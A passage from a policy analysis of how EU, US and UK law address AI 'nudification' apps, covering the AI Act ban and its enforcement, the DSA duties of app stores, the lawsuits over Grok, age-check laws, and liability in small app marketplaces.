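An app sold for undressing classmates clearly meets the first condition. A general video generator that undresses a test picture on the first request, as some did in the Tech Transparency Project's tests, probably meets the second. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. The provider also has to correct reported misuse, so a filter that worked at launch isn't enough if users have since found a way round it.

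Unlike app review, the ban covers the whole AI system, including the part on a remote server, so it still applies if a developer adds the banned function after a store has approved the app.

But the ban covers only genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It doesn't cover a tool that puts a clothed woman in a bikini, so it would miss many of the Grok pictures from January. Privacy or harassment law may still apply to those.

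The rules are also looser for models that anyone can download. When people get around the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the model. This is sensible because a developer can't recall a file from thousands of computers, but anyone who wants to build a nudify site can still use those copies.

### Who enforces the ban, and how it began

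National authorities handle most enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles systems built by the same company or group as their underlying model, and the Commission supervises AI built into very large platforms. A national authority therefore handles a photo app that uses another company's model, while Grok inside X is supervised at EU level. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

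The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudify company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the service would matter more to such a company than the fine.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest nudify sites were still reachable in at least two EU countries on the ban's first day, based on an analysis by Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the top ten were still up, and that only a site governed by Estonian law seemed to have gone. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the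 EU. One person can make several visits, and some visitors probably left without making anything. But removing every nudify app from both official app stores would not have prevented any of these visits.

One day is too short to judge the law, so it is fairer to look at the preparations, which look patchy. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the country's Green party, which had campaigned for the ban. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier.

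*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explains why a ban on tools also depends on intermediaries. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. For 22 members, the association came from a "gateway" page, which put a nudify tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. The page's owner may never run an AI system, so the ban may not cover the page. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover such pages and to make app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve.

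They also propose "failure to prevent" liability, which Britain already applies to bribery. It makes a company liable for wrongdoing by people acting for it unless it had adequate procedures to stop it. For an app store or a payment firm, this would come close to Kraakman's gatekeeper liability, with a defence for companies that can show they tried to prevent the wrongdoing.

### American and British law

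The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-made image. It does not cover making the image. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

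The Act helps a woman whose picture is on a social network, but it does little about a nudify service that sends the picture only to its customer. It also doesn't govern which apps Apple or Google list.

State laws also mostly punish individuals. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examined 63 of them from 44 states and found only five that explicitly address technology companies. Some of those five cover only the sites where images appear, but Tennessee and Arkansas have laws that cover the tools used to make them. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed for, so it can apply before anyone has used the tool. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the maker of an image generator if someone has used it for deepfakes and the maker had no reasonable safeguards.

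Minnesota passed a more direct law in May 2026. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image with it. The law doesn't cover the underlying AI models, and it probably doesn't cover app stores either, since a store doesn't own or control the apps it lists.

Britain has targeted both the people who use nudify services and those who supply them. In England and Wales, it has been a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent since January 2024, and to create or request one without consent since February 2026. The newer offences cover customers of nudify services even if they never share the pictures. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain has also enacted a 48-hour removal rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Ministers had put that rule into the Crime and Policing Bill, and chose the same bill for a ban on creating and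 supplying nudification tools.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Sherman reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in late November 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. California's attorney general had already opened an investigation. Private plaintiffs had also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who filed in January. The state cases are only days old, so there is no ruling on whether the company is liable.

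Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. SpaceX could argue that users asked for the pictures and posted them. The states can make a good case that the company did more than host other people's material, because Grok produced the pictures. If courts accept that, the makers of other image generators will face the same risk.

Unlike Apple's private warnings to xAI, a court order could apply to the model wherever people use it, including the website and X, and a judge could penalise the company for breaking it. The states can also demand internal records in the case, which might show how many images Grok made in private and when the company knew about them. But a case like this can take years, while Apple acted within weeks.

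Attorneys general can also win large settlements. Sherman points to the $17 billion settlement they reached with Meta in August 2026 and wants them to pursue Apple and Google next. That would be a harder case, because the stores didn't make the images and Section 230 applies more clearly to a store that lists other companies' apps than to Grok.

### What the DSA requires of app stores

EU law places duties on app stores as well as on the AI service's maker, since the DSA requires stores to act on reports of illegal content. A store isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and it has no general duty to look for it. Once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection.

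The DSA takes its definition of "illegal" from other laws, so the AI Act's ban strengthens these reports. A report about a nudify app now raises a much simpler question than the Berlin commissioner's report on DeepSeek did, and a reviewer can often answer it from the developer's advertising.

The largest platforms, including both official stores, are also subject to the yearly risk assessments and audits described earlier, so they can't just wait for reports. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

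On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta for information about nudify apps, according to its announcement. It wants to know whether they assessed the risks properly and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Including Google Search and Meta was sensible, since search results and advertisements also lead to websites that no app store reviews.

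A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found wrongdoing. But the questions cover information missing from Apple's and Google's published totals. If the Commission asks how many nudify apps each store rejected, and how many it approved but later removed, it could estimate the share that app review misses much more closely than any outside researcher has.

### Age checks at the app store

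Several American states have passed laws requiring app stores to check every user's age. Utah passed the first in March 2025, with its main duties due to start in May 2026, and Texas and Louisiana followed. The Texas law requires a store to verify the age of each account holder, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase.

On 23 December 2025, just over a week before the Texas law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a child could come in or buy a book. Texas appealed.

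From January 2027, California law requires the operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. The law doesn't require identity documents, so it intrudes less on adults, but a child can enter a false age if no parent is there.

These laws would do little against nudify apps, because parents would still rely on age ratings that can be badly wrong. Adults could also still download the same app and use it on a picture of a child. The laws might help with companion chatbots, where the child is the user and a parent who sees the request may know enough to refuse.

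### Do the DSA and the DMA contradict each other?

In November 2025 Apple's legal vice-president, Kyle Andeer, answered questions from the Commission about scams and the protection of minors in the App Store. In the letter, which MacRumors quotes, he complained that the Commission presses Apple to protect people inside its store while the DMA stops it from using the same protections outside, which he wrote "defies all logic".

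The best reply is that the DSA covers what Apple does in a store that it runs and profits from, while the DMA covers whether Apple may stop people from getting apps elsewhere. A city can require a large market hall to meet strict hygiene rules and still forbid its owner to close every other food shop. The DMA doesn't stop Apple from rejecting fraudulent or nudify apps in the App Store, which is where the watchdogs found the failures.

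Apple has a stronger argument about purchase links, because both laws apply to them inside its own store. Scammers can use the links that the DMA requires Apple to allow. Apple's August 2026 terms eased this conflict by restricting links in apps for children, apparently with the Commission's agreement.

Apple also has a point about legal content that many parents don't want on a phone, such as Hot Tub. For nudify tools that the AI Act bans, the conflict is mostly gone, since the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with other EU laws and doesn't entitle anyone to distribute an illegal product. Andeer is right about the broader problem that people who leave the App Store move to places with weaker rules, as small marketplaces show.

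### Who answers for a nudify app in a small marketplace?

Suppose a marketplace with 12 staff and €2 million in turnover carries a notarized iPhone app that openly undresses people in photographs. The marketplace is small enough to be exempt from many of the DSA's duties. The strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty under the DSA | Small marketplace | Apple's App Store and Google Play |
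|---|---|---|
| Accept reports of illegal content and decide on them promptly | Yes | Yes |
| Give a developer reasons for a removal | Yes | Yes |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised expert groups | No | Yes |
| Take measures to protect minors | No | Yes |
| Check who the traders selling through it are | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, with a yearly audit | No | Yes |

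A larger rival such as Epic is too large for the exemption, so its store has all the duties in the table except the last, which applies only if the store reaches 45 million users.

The developer answers first, under the AI Act. If the developer is a shell company outside Europe, the authorities may never collect a fine.

The small marketplace can be held liable only after it learns about the app, through a report or some other way. The woman in the picture is the person most likely to complain, but she may not know which app made it. If she finds out and reports the app, the marketplace has to act quickly or risk liability, even though it is small, and removing one app isn't expensive.

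Apple has the most effective power to stop the app but the weakest duty to use it. It can withdraw the app's notarization and stop new installs within hours. But the Commission designated the App Store under the DSA, and this app isn't in the App Store, so Apple has no clear DSA duty to look for it or assess its risk. Apple could refuse to notarize the app because EU law bans it, and after 2 December it would have a strong defence if the developer complained under the DMA. It could also leave the matter to the marketplace.

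National authorities can break this deadlock. The EU's market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, let them order online services to remove content or restrict access to it when there is a serious risk and nothing else works. An order to withdraw the app's signature would be better, because it would stop new installs from every marketplace and website, but it's less clear that those rules allow it. Either order would be considerably better than a phone call to Apple, because it would come from a public body applying a published law and the developer could challenge it in court. Neither order would shut down the service's website, so the authority would have to send its next order to the website's host.
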